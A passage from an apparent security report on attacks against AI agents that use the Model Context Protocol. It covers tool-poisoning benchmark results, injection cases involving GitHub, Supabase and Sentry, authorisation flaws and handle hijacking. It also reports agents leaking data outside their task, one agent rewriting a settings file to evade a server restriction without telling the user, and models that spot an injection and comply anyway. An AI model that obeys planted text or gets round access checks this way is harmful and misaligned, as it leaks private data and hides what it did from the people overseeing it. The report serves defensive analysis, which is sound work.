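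The average success rate was 40.35%. It ranged from 19.74% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 60.94% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The average includes one attack that doesn't require a dishonest operator, in which an honest tool retrieves a poisoned document. The figures for individual attacks are more informative:

| Attack in MCP Security Bench | Average over ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool requests information it doesn't need | 76.50% | 98.75% |
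| Result pretends to come from the user | 45.69% | 0.33% |
| Result reports a false error | 39.21% | 1.31% |
| Description contains a hostile instruction | 20.21% | 48.85% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a hostile result but followed a hostile description about half the time. It also supplied unnecessary information almost every time. The paper's example is the language model's name, which an agent has little reason to protect, so the 76.5% average does not show that agents would give away passwords as readily.

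Zhang's team concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because an attack often requires the agent to use tools competently. This explains why the weakest models scored well, since an agent that can't complete its own task may also fail at the attacker's. But GPT-5 was an exception, with the second-highest task completion rate and a below-average rate of successful attacks.

### Results for newer models

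Tests from 2026 provide little evidence that more capable agents are less safe. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested combinations of 18 models, 12 agent frameworks and 45 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall. Amazon's Nova Pro was the most vulnerable model, with a 49.7% attack success rate, compared with 0.4% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 tests and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned tool description. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent, sometimes identifying the text as a prompt injection and then making the harmful call anyway.

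In 64.9% of the successful attacks, the agent issued the call the attacker wanted. In another 23.0%, it contacted the attacker's machine. The secret reached that machine in the remaining 12.1%, or fewer than 3% of all tests.

Nine of the frameworks had success rates between 23% and 26%, which suggests that the choice of framework hardly matters. Cursor is a finished product with its own detailed prompt, whereas frameworks leave much of the prompt to the developer, so its earlier result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. None of the twelve frameworks contained a deliberate defence against tool poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about this to four vendors, which rejected all five.

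In October 2026, Birhan and colleagues published much higher figures. Attacks through servers and tools succeeded 44.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, 61.8% against GPT-5.5, 64.8% against Gemini 3.1 and 73.9% against Grok 4.3. The gap between Opus 4.7 in this study and Opus 4.8 in the other is too large to attribute to one model update. Birhan's team included attacks that the model cannot see, such as a server that reports success while giving the attacker remote control of the machine. Even a model that is better at refusing suspicious instructions cannot stop code that is already running. The team also used a language model to judge many of the outcomes.

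*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found a similar split when web pages register tools for a visiting agent. Misleading descriptions generally worked less well on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on two older models. When the attack only needed a malicious tool to be present, the newer models still called it in 94% to 100% of cases.

### Producing malicious tools and detecting them

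In *MalTool* (February 2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues studied malicious code in tools rather than tool descriptions. They listed thirteen harmful behaviours, such as sending files to an outside address, searching for credentials, deleting records and encrypting the agent's memory, and asked language models to write tools that did these things. A program then ran each tool in a closed environment to check whether it worked, and rejected tools that were too similar to earlier ones.

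The team stated openly in its requests that the code was for an attack, yet every model it tested produced working tools for all thirteen behaviours. The average cost per tool was 1.7 cents with GPT-5.2, 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.6 cents with Gemini 3 Pro. Most of this code is short, and a competent programmer could write it by hand. The low cost matters more than the models' ability to write the code, because it lets an attacker produce hundreds of different versions, which makes it harder to recognise one tool from having seen another.

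The team produced 1,300 tools that did nothing but harm, and hid similar code in 5,727 real tools. They then tested six scanners on these and on 1,147 collections of apparently honest tools. The averages below cover the 1,300 purely harmful tools and the honest collections:

| Scanner | Malicious tools caught | Honest collections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 17% |
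| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 1% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 38% |
| Bandit | 59% | 63% |
| Any of the six | 74% | 66% |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, found nothing because the tools did not resemble known malware. Bandit looks for risky programming patterns, which honest tools also contain, so its warnings are almost no evidence of intent. Cisco's scanner was the most useful for detecting theft. Among the purely harmful tools, it caught at least 93% of those that sent data to an outside address, misused credentials or downloaded a program, but none of those that tampered with a database or monopolised the processor. When the researchers hid code for the first three attacks inside working tools, it caught between 48% and 86%.

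Zhao and colleagues had similarly poor results with 120 generated servers. The scanner mcp-scan, which focuses on tool descriptions, detected four of them. It also has to start a server to examine it, so any malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes. Tencent's scanner did better on harmful code and launch settings than on misleading text, but each scan took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents.

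Descriptions are no easier to check. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that applied the recommended checks, and it rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios while wrongly flagging 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Koi's system had an advantage over most of these scanners in the postmark-mcp case because it could compare the new version with earlier ones instead of checking code in isolation.

### What the operator cannot see or decide

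Hu and colleagues point out that a tool normally cannot access the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent includes them in the arguments. To learn more, a remote operator has to either get the model to send more or find a flaw like the one in mcp-remote.

The operator of a local server can avoid this limit by reading files. Agents often store their memory, documents and credentials on the same disk, and an unrestricted server can open them without involving the model. The developer of the shop's database package could obtain every customer record even if the agent never looked one up. Sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and connections, would remove much of this advantage.

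An operator cannot control whether or when the model calls a tool. The tool's description can make a call more likely, but the operator usually doesn't know which model will read it or what the user will ask. Given the range in Shaikh and Montaruli's results, the same text might work on half the attempts with one model and almost never with another. An operator who puts the attack in the tool's code avoids this problem, provided the tool is useful enough that agents keep calling it.

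## Malicious users and other tenants

A malicious user already has permission to talk to the agent or call its server, and wants data or actions that the permission doesn't cover. A customer in the online shop's chat window can only type, and has to get the model to make the tool calls. An employee with an account on the shop's systems may be able to send requests straight to a server, without the agent. A rival business that also buys from the translation company is another tenant of the same server. It has its own agent and a valid token, and only the translation company's code keeps it away from the shop's text. (Callers with no account at all must first find a server that lets them in over the network.)

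### When asking is enough

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), citing 404 Media, reports that hackers used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram profiles. They used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the assistant to change the account's email address. The new address let them complete the two-factor login. Telegram messages that 404 Media reviewed suggest the method had worked for several months.

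The hackers did not have to disguise the request. Support desks routinely change email addresses, so a filter for suspicious instructions would have found little. The request lacked proof that the person asking owned the account, which ordinary software can require before making the change.

A user can also turn an agent against outsiders. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug-bounty company Intigriti earned over $50,000 in rewards by testing customer-service chatbots for a few weekends. Many chatbots will email a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire forged a sender address to pass as a genuine customer, then got a chatbot to write what was effectively a phishing email and send it to someone else from the company's address.

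The attacker targeted the company by forging an identity and the recipient by phishing. A user who gave a stranger's address without impersonating anyone might do the same harm through a feature open to everybody. That user misuses a permission they have, and the owner's remedy is to restrict what the agent may send and to whom. Malicious users, by contrast, exceed their permission in a way that harms the owner or the owner's other customers. Access control can stop them, but it can't prevent harm from an action that is allowed.

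### One service account for every customer

The shop's database server logs in with a single password that opens every customer's record. Such a login, which belongs to a program instead of a person, is a service account. It lets one customer reach another's order in a few steps:

1. A customer logs in to the shop's website and opens the chat, so the host has a record of who they are.
2. The customer asks for the delivery address on order 8842, which belongs to someone else, and says it is a gift for a relative.
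3. The model calls the lookup tool with the number 8842. The call names the tool and the order but not the customer.
4. The server sends the query to the database with its own password.
5. The database confirms that the service account may read the order, and returns it.
6. The host adds the record to the context, and the model reads out the address.

Every component has worked as designed. The customer's identity dropped out at step 3, and the later checks concerned only the service account.

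The protocol does not prevent this. In May 2026 the NSA noted that MCP let developers decide whether to associate a session with an identity. The July revision removed sessions, but authorisation is still optional. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the model's place between the user and the server. In a conventional web application, the program the user logs in to sends their identity with each request. A language model is often an outside service that keeps no record of the user, and nobody can rely on it to pass an identity on correctly. Many developers therefore have the server obtain authorisation once and reuse it for whoever calls next. The paper blames these implementations, not the specification.

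The team wrote a program that follows each tool from the incoming call to any sensitive operation and looks for a check on the caller. It found insecure authorisation in 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%). Even among popular servers, those with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, only about a third passed. These are counts of flawed code, and an attacker must also be able to reach the server to exploit it. Some run as local processes, which strangers cannot call unless somebody exposes them.

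The flawed servers included one for the messaging service Slack and one for Amazon's cloud billing data. Each logged in at startup with powerful credentials and used them for every later call. Anyone able to call the Slack server could read or post messages, and Slack would have received only the server's valid credentials. An investigator at the shop would also have difficulty identifying who made a request, because the database log would list every lookup under the service account.

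### Why checking the model's argument is not enough

Adding a customer number to the tool's schema and having the server check it would not limit access to one customer. The model fills in that number, and the server can check it only against the service account's credential, which allows access to every customer.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with hotel reservations. The user was allowed to see data for three hotels but was working on one. The model named a hotel in each call, and the server checked that the user had access to it. In 41 trials, the user gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures. The agents requested them in 26 trials, and the server supplied them each time. Claude Opus 5 made the request in all 18 of its trials, while three versions of GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of theirs.

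The user was authorized to access all three hotels, so the agents in this test went outside the task without bypassing any permissions. The result matters for the shop because only the credential limited what the server would return in the test, and the shop's credential has no such limit.

A standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data reduced Claude's leaks from 18 in 18 trials to none in 18. But Baig's team tried the instruction only on Claude and GPT-5.6, the two models that also resisted cruder attacks. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with a fake system directive typed by the user in all 18 trials, while Claude complied in none of 13 and GPT-5.6 in none of 15. A business that relies on the model's refusal would have to test it again after every model update.

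The researchers also removed the hotel field from the tool's schema, so the server took the hotel from the session's settings. After that, no call naming another hotel succeeded. In 12 of 56 trials, though, the agent got the other hotel's data by running commands on the machine to rewrite or replace the file that held those settings. Gemini did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in one of 13, and no agent told the user. The file was plain text, and a cryptographically signed token would have blocked the forgery because the agent does not have the key to sign a new one.

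The shop can fix this by having the host attach a signed token that identifies the logged-in customer. The model would still supply an order number, but the server would return the order only if it belonged to the customer named in the token. If the server then needs to call another service, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends token exchange, in which the server trades the token it received for a new one meant for that service. This leaves a record of who requested the action and avoids forwarding the customer's original token, a practice the specification forbids.

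### Valid accounts and the AI Engine plugin

Employees usually have more access than customers, so requests that exceed their permissions are harder to recognise. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that an agent's document search can return files the user isn't allowed to see if it ignores the access rights on the originals. For example, a clerk who cannot open the payroll folder might ask the company's assistant what a colleague earns.

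Someone with an account may also be able to bypass the model. AI Engine, a WordPress plugin with more than 100,000 active installations, includes an MCP server through which AI agents can manage a site. According to Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025), versions 2.8.0 to 2.8.3 opened this server to any logged-in user, including subscribers, who normally have almost no rights. Site owners could set a secret token, but if a request left it out, the plugin only checked that the user was logged in. A subscriber could then call the tool that edits user accounts, become an administrator, and upload new code to the site.

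The attacker did not need to persuade a model. Nor did the attacker need to be an insider in the usual sense, because many WordPress sites let anyone register as a subscriber, as SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-5071* points out.

The flaw was critical only on sites where the owner had turned on the developer tools and the MCP module, which is off by default. The Coalition for Secure AI's figure of over 100,000 affected sites is the total number of installations. Wordfence's own researchers found the flaw on 21 May 2025, and the developer released a patch on 18 June that restricts access to administrators by default.

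A similar error appeared in the plugin's newer login method the following year. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) reports that any valid OAuth token, which a program receives after a user logs in, gave access to the administrator's tools. In both cases, the plugin checked that the caller had an account but not what that account was allowed to do. Version 3.5.0 fixed the newer error in May 2026.

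### Tenants who share a server

A tenant's attack may look like ordinary use, because a faulty server can return other customers' data in response to an innocent question. Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that users might be able to see other organisations' data. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that the bug seems to have been present from the start, although a user's own permissions limited what could leak. Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and on 16 June notified every customer with at least one user of the server. Asana did not explain the coding error in its incident report, according to Lyons in The Register.

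No attacker was involved, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed the exposed information. The coalition's figure of up to 1,000 affected enterprises is therefore best read as a count of organisations at risk, not of known thefts. Asana had to ask its customers to look for and delete any data that wasn't theirs, but a malicious tenant could have kept it.

Developers can create a similar leak without making an obvious mistake. Kodem's *CVE-2026-25536* describes a flaw in the official MCP development kit for TypeScript. Each client numbers its requests by counting upwards, so two clients can easily use the same number. If a server handles both through one shared connection object, it may send one client's answer to the other. An attacker could not choose whose data arrived, but could keep sending requests and save whatever came back. The advisory in Docker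 Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* calls the shared object the "natural but incorrect pattern" for servers that keep no sessions. The flaw affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, and the maintainers fixed it in version 1.26.0 in February 2026.

### State handle hijacking

A tenant can also misuse the handles that have replaced session identifiers since July 2026. Suppose the translation company accepts long documents and lets clients collect the results later. The shop's agent submits a batch of complaints and receives the handle `job-10482`. The rival business has just received `job-10481` for its own job and guesses the next number. It sends a request with its own valid token and the shop's handle. The server verifies the token, finds the job and returns the shop's complaints, because it doesn't check that the token and the job have the same owner.

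Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls this state handle hijacking. It recommends long random handles, which are hard to guess, and says that expiry dates can reduce the risk further. Neither measure helps much if the attacker has copied a fresh handle from a log or a shared chat. The stronger repair is to store each job under the verified user's identity together with the handle:

| Where the server stores the shop's job | What the rival's request looks up | Result |
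|---|---|---|
| `job-10482` | `job-10482` | The shop's complaints |
| `shop:job-10482` | `rival:job-10482` | Nothing |

The server must take the first part of that key from the verified token. If it accepted a name from the request, the rival could write "shop" there. The guidance recommends this way of storing jobs but does not require it. A server without authorisation has no verified identity to store, so anyone who can reach the server and has the handle can use it.

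The repair separates only parties that have different tokens. If the shop's host presents the same token for all its customers, the translation company's server files all their jobs under `shop`. One customer could then paste another's handle into the chat and ask the agent to fetch the result, and the server would allow it because the owner matches. To prevent this, the shop needs either a separate token for each customer or a check in the host that the handle belongs to the logged-in customer.

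## Outsiders who plant instructions in data the agent reads

Outsiders can only plant instructions in content that an honest server will later return to an agent, such as a support ticket, an email, a web page, an issue in a code repository or an error report. They have no account with the victim, run no server and never talk to the agent. They have to guess whether an agent will read the content and which tools the agent will have when it does.

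When a stranger files a ticket asking the online shop's agent for another customer's address, the ticket server correctly returns the message word for word. Verifying the server's software and encrypting the connection would not help, because nobody has tampered with either. These measures show which program supplied the text, but not who wrote the ticket or whether the agent should act on it.

A malicious server operator could send the model the same words and would be better placed to exploit them, because the operator receives whatever the model puts in a call to their tool, while an outsider sees only what the agent sends somewhere they can look. But the shop can disconnect a dishonest operator's server, whereas it can't stop strangers from writing to its support address without closing the address to customers too.

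### Three requirements for a leak

An agent can leak data to an outsider if it can access private data, reads content that the outsider can influence, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

The shop's support agent meets all three requirements. It can look up names and addresses in the customer database, it reads tickets from anyone, and it can send email. Removing any one of these abilities should prevent the leak, but each is harder to remove than it looks. Without the database server, the agent could still fetch other customers' tickets, which also contain private details. Without the email server, the shop would still have to check for other ways the agent could send data out. For example, if the agent could post replies to a ticket, the ticket's author could read the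 stolen address there.

The three requirements apply only to leaks. A planted ticket can get the agent to misstate the refund policy or cancel an order even if the agent cannot read private data or send anything to the attacker.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed that GitHub's official MCP server can meet all three requirements by itself. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a test account with a public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a bug report or suggestion) in a public repository, so the researchers planted their instructions in an issue there.

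Willison quotes part of the issue in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In it, the attacker praised the game, complained that its author was not widely recognised, and proposed a remedy that involved reading the README of every repository the author had. The wording contained no technical trick, and a person might have taken it for a clumsy compliment.

The account's owner then asked Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue and used the owner's GitHub access to open the private repositories. It put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the owner's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

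Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the attack. The researchers point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. They also argue that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because the code had no flaw. They recommend limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have blocked this attack but would also block legitimate work that spans several repositories.

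In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This scanning can catch a stolen key before it leaks, but it would probably have missed everything leaked in the demonstration, because private information such as a salary doesn't look like a credential.

### The Supabase demonstration

A few weeks later, General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack through Supabase, a database service. In their scenario, a software business keeps its support tickets in the same database as a private table of tokens for other services. The attacker files a ticket with instructions for Cursor's coding agent to read the private table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. When a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent follows the instructions, and the attacker can then read the tokens by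 reopening the ticket.

Supabase databases can restrict which rows each user sees through row-level security. The agent connected through an account named `service_role`, which according to Willison bypasses those restrictions. Supabase disputed that wording in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), writing that the restrictions "remain fully enforced" but that the connection in this case had higher privileges. The two descriptions are compatible, because the database applied its rules correctly and those rules did not restrict that account. The shop has the same problem with its database password, which gives access to every customer's record.

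Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It had already tried wrapping query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents to production data, the live records of real customers. This is sound advice for someone building an application, but the shop can't follow it because a support agent needs access to real orders.

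Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have prevented the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. Willison thinks this mode removes one of the three requirements for the attack. That is true only if the agent has no other way to send data out, such as a tool that sends messages or opens web addresses. Supabase still ranks prompt injection as the main concern in read-only mode.

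### Fake error reports

In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security described an attack in which planted text leads an agent to run the attacker's code. It used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website's code often contains a Sentry key, called a DSN, with which visitors' browsers submit reports. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish, because its holder can send reports but not read them. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, sets out the steps:

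1. The attacker copies the key from the target's website.
2. They submit a fake error report, formatted so that part of it looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors.
4. The agent fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server and takes the fake advice for genuine.
5. The agent runs the recommended command with the developer's privileges.

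According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the command ran an attacker-controlled npm package. This let the attacker access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. Once running, the package can send data out by itself, so restricting the agent's email or web tools would not prevent the leak.

When only people read error reports, a fake one was a minor nuisance that might waste an hour of a developer's time. Publishing the key became much riskier once developers let agents that can run commands read the reports.

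Tenet reported an 85% success rate across agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. One likely reason is that the planted command looked like part of the task, since the developer had asked the agent to fix errors and the text appeared to explain how. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it.

The accounts differ on how many real businesses were involved. Tenet wrote that more than 100 agents acted on its fake reports "in controlled testing", whereas SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes AI assistants at more than 100 companies running Tenet's test code. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use to send them fake reports, but some of these organisations may not use an agent to read their errors.

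Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, told Sentry about the attack on 3 June, six days before publishing it. Sentry added a content filter, but an attacker can reword a report to get past such filters. SC Media notes that a broader fix is difficult as long as agents treat untrusted output as commands.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

Most tests give much lower rates than Tenet's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. To succeed, a planted text usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its reply to the user.

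About 3% of attack attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than agents that wrote code (2.5%). One template told the model that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which tool call they wanted. A stranger writing to the shop has neither advantage. But requiring concealment lowers the rates, and someone who only wants a customer's address may not care whether the shop finds out afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of those did not count because its reply did not meet the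 other criteria.

Developers have since published results for newer models. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026).

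| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a constrained environment | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an attacker that adapts | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against an attacker that adapts | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
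| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |

Results are comparable only within the same kind of test, because a model's resistance can depend heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding but followed the planted instructions in more than one in six attacks when using a graphical interface. Businesses also cannot assume that all models of the same generation are equally safe, since GPT-6 Sol followed planted instructions about fourteen times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

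OpenAI's internal test may overstate Astra's resistance to attacks, because the company trained the model against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to evaluate it. A test on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions is more independent. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, with an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

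Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports progress on Gray Swan's attacks, describing Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Even so, no developer's models appear to be immune. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, includes successful attacks on models from every leading provider. PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark with attacks that work on Gemini 4 Carbon.

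All these figures measure how models behave in staged tasks, and none measures what share of real tickets or web pages contain an attack. Gray Swan's three-week public bug bounty on agents in production came closer to real conditions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind.

### Why repeated attempts matter

A stranger can send the shop fifty tickets with little more effort than one, or send the same ticket to fifty shops. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% per attempt, the chance over fifty attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

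| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 10% | 34% |

The lower rates still help the shop a great deal. At a 0.21% success rate, an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for a 50% chance of getting through at least once, and a support desk might notice 330 strange tickets. A company whose agent reads thousands of web pages a day has less protection, because nobody looks at the pages.

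The formula fails when the outcomes of different attempts are correlated. Suppose one planted text in twenty always works and the other nineteen never do. The average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it fifty times still has only a 5% chance of success. To reach 92%, they would have to write a new text for each attempt.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface show this kind of dependence. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts. In the test, it was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts helped little against them.

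An attacker may also improve the odds of later attempts by learning from failures or reusing a success. In Gray Swan's competition, participants saw the agent's response at once and could revise their text. Successes still accumulated at a roughly steady rate for most models, but for a few the rate rose sharply, probably because a participant had found an effective template and reused it. When the organisers later reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

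An attacker with a text known to work therefore has far better odds than the average attempt, and can send it to every business that uses a similar agent. Finding that text is harder outside a competition. The stranger who writes to the shop can't watch the agent work, and may get no feedback until a stolen address arrives. They could practise on their own copy of a popular agent first, but they would still have to guess the shop's instructions and tools. The shop can also disrupt these attempts by blocking a sender after the first suspicious ticket or by changing what its agent can do.

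### Can planted text steal a handle?

Nik Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the handles that replaced session identifiers in the July 2026 MCP specification are credentials in practice. Unlike session identifiers, handles are in the model's context, so an outsider could steal one by planting text that gets the model to reveal it.

An attacker could plant instructions in a ticket to make the shop's agent email the attacker the handle for a batch of complaints at the translation company. If the translation server returns the job to anyone who presents the handle, the attacker can get the whole batch, including complaints the agent never retrieved.

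Kale also warns about handles that an attacker inserts. A rival with an account at the translation company could open a job and plant the job's handle in a ticket. If the agent then added the shop's complaints to that job, the rival could collect them without the agent emailing anything.

Both attacks, like state handle hijacking by another tenant, work only if the server doesn't check who owns the job. If the server stores each job under the verified user's identity, as the maintainers recommend, the stolen handle is useless without the shop's access token, and the shop's agent can't write to the rival's job. Kale similarly calls for servers to validate the handle on every request and tie long-running tasks to an identity, and he does not expect cleaning up the conversation to be enough.

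The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many developers will do this work. Kale is right that the protocol now leaves more of it to them, and that a handle works like a password on a server without authorisation. But his title overstates the risk for servers that verify ownership. An attacker who can make the agent email a handle can also make it email any private data it can read, so stealing a handle gives the attacker the most extra access when the job holds data the agent can't see or stays open after the conversation ends.

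Kale describes another new way to attack through MCP Apps, a feature that lets a server supply interactive web pages for the host to display. An outsider could store a malicious script in data that such a page later shows, and the script would run when a user opened the page. The host confines these pages to a sandbox, which limits the damage. The attack doesn't require the model to follow an instruction, so training the model to resist planted instructions wouldn't prevent it.

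## Network attackers

An outsider who plants text needs the model to follow it. A network attacker instead intercepts messages between programs or sends requests of their own, and needs neither an account nor the model's cooperation. There are four positions from which to do this:

| Position | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can send |
|---|---|---|---|
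| On the path between host and server, such as whoever runs a Wi-Fi hotspot | Unencrypted messages and tokens | Unencrypted messages; can block any traffic | Requests with a stolen token |
| Anywhere on the internet, calling an exposed server | Replies to the attacker's own requests | Whatever the server's tools can change | Any request the server accepts without a credential |
| On the same local network as the server | The same, including from servers that the internet can't reach | The same | The same |
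| In the user's browser, as a web page | Normally nothing from other sites, unless DNS rebinding works | Whatever the tools of a server on the user's computer can change | Requests to servers on the user's computer |

At the online shop, an attacker could intercept traffic anywhere between the host and the translation company. A stranger on the internet can't call the ticket server because it is on the internal network, but a visitor's laptop on the office Wi-Fi might be able to. None of these attackers can reach the database server directly, because it doesn't use the network. Hostile web pages mainly threaten the shop's developers, who may run test servers on the laptops they use for browsing.

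### What encryption stops

TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with "https", prevents an interceptor from reading or altering messages and lets the client check that it has reached the right machine. Without TLS, an interceptor could copy the shop's access token and use it to call the translation server. They could also poison a tool without running a server, by rewriting its description on the way to the model.

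The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization Security Considerations* requires HTTPS for authorisation servers and for the addresses that receive login codes, except those on the user's own machine. It also recommends short-lived tokens, which limit how long an attacker can use a stolen token. But these rules are part of MCP's authorisation scheme, which is optional.

Even with TLS, an interceptor can see which machines communicate, when and roughly how much, and can cut the connection. A certificate shows that the client has reached the translation company's server, but not that the company is honest or that a particular caller should have access. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assumed in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that attackers could not break TLS, but still found at least one flaw in the login process of each of the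 119 servers they tested.

### Intermediaries that decrypt the traffic

TLS protects a message only as far as the first machine that decrypts it. Many businesses put a gateway or load balancer in front of their servers, and some send all their employees' traffic through a company proxy. Anyone who controls a machine that decrypts and forwards messages can read and change them, even if every connection is encrypted.

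The July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes traffic easier for gateways to sort, because clients now repeat the method and tool name from the request body in HTTP headers. According to the release announcement, gateways can authorise requests from these headers alone. An attacker might therefore name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. To prevent this, the specification requires any server that processes the body to reject a request if the two differ. A gateway in front of an older server can't rely on that check.

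A server can also have the client copy selected arguments into headers. Web software often logs headers, so if the translation company marked a customer's email address for copying, the address could end up in the logs of several machines.

Some intermediaries also store replies. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol has required servers to label tool lists and documents "public" or "private" to control whether shared caches may keep them. If a server wrongly labels one customer's document public, a cache might give it to another customer. Someone who controls a cache could send a poisoned tool description to every client that uses the cache.

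An attacker who controls a relay between the host and the language model could do even more. Some businesses reach several models through one reseller, which receives the agent's full context and passes it on. A dishonest reseller could read the whole conversation, including customer records. It could also alter the model's reply, for example by changing the recipient in a call to the email tool, and the host would carry out the altered call with genuine credentials. MCP's authorisation rules don't cover this connection. A certificate check wouldn't help either, because the host is connected to the reseller the business chose.

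### DNS rebinding

Websites can sometimes reach a server that accepts connections only from its own machine, though developers often assume such a server is private. The user's browser is on the same machine, and it runs scripts from every site the user visits. Browsers restrict these scripts with the same-origin rule, which normally lets a page read replies only from the site it came from. The browser identifies a site by its name, but DNS, the internet's directory of names, determines which machine that name leads to.

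DNS rebinding takes advantage of this difference:

1. The user opens a page on the attacker's site. DNS gives the browser the address of the attacker's machine.
2. The attacker changes the DNS entry so that the name now leads to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself.
3. A script on the page sends another request to the same name, and the browser delivers it to a server on the user's computer.
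4. The name hasn't changed, so the browser lets the script read the reply.

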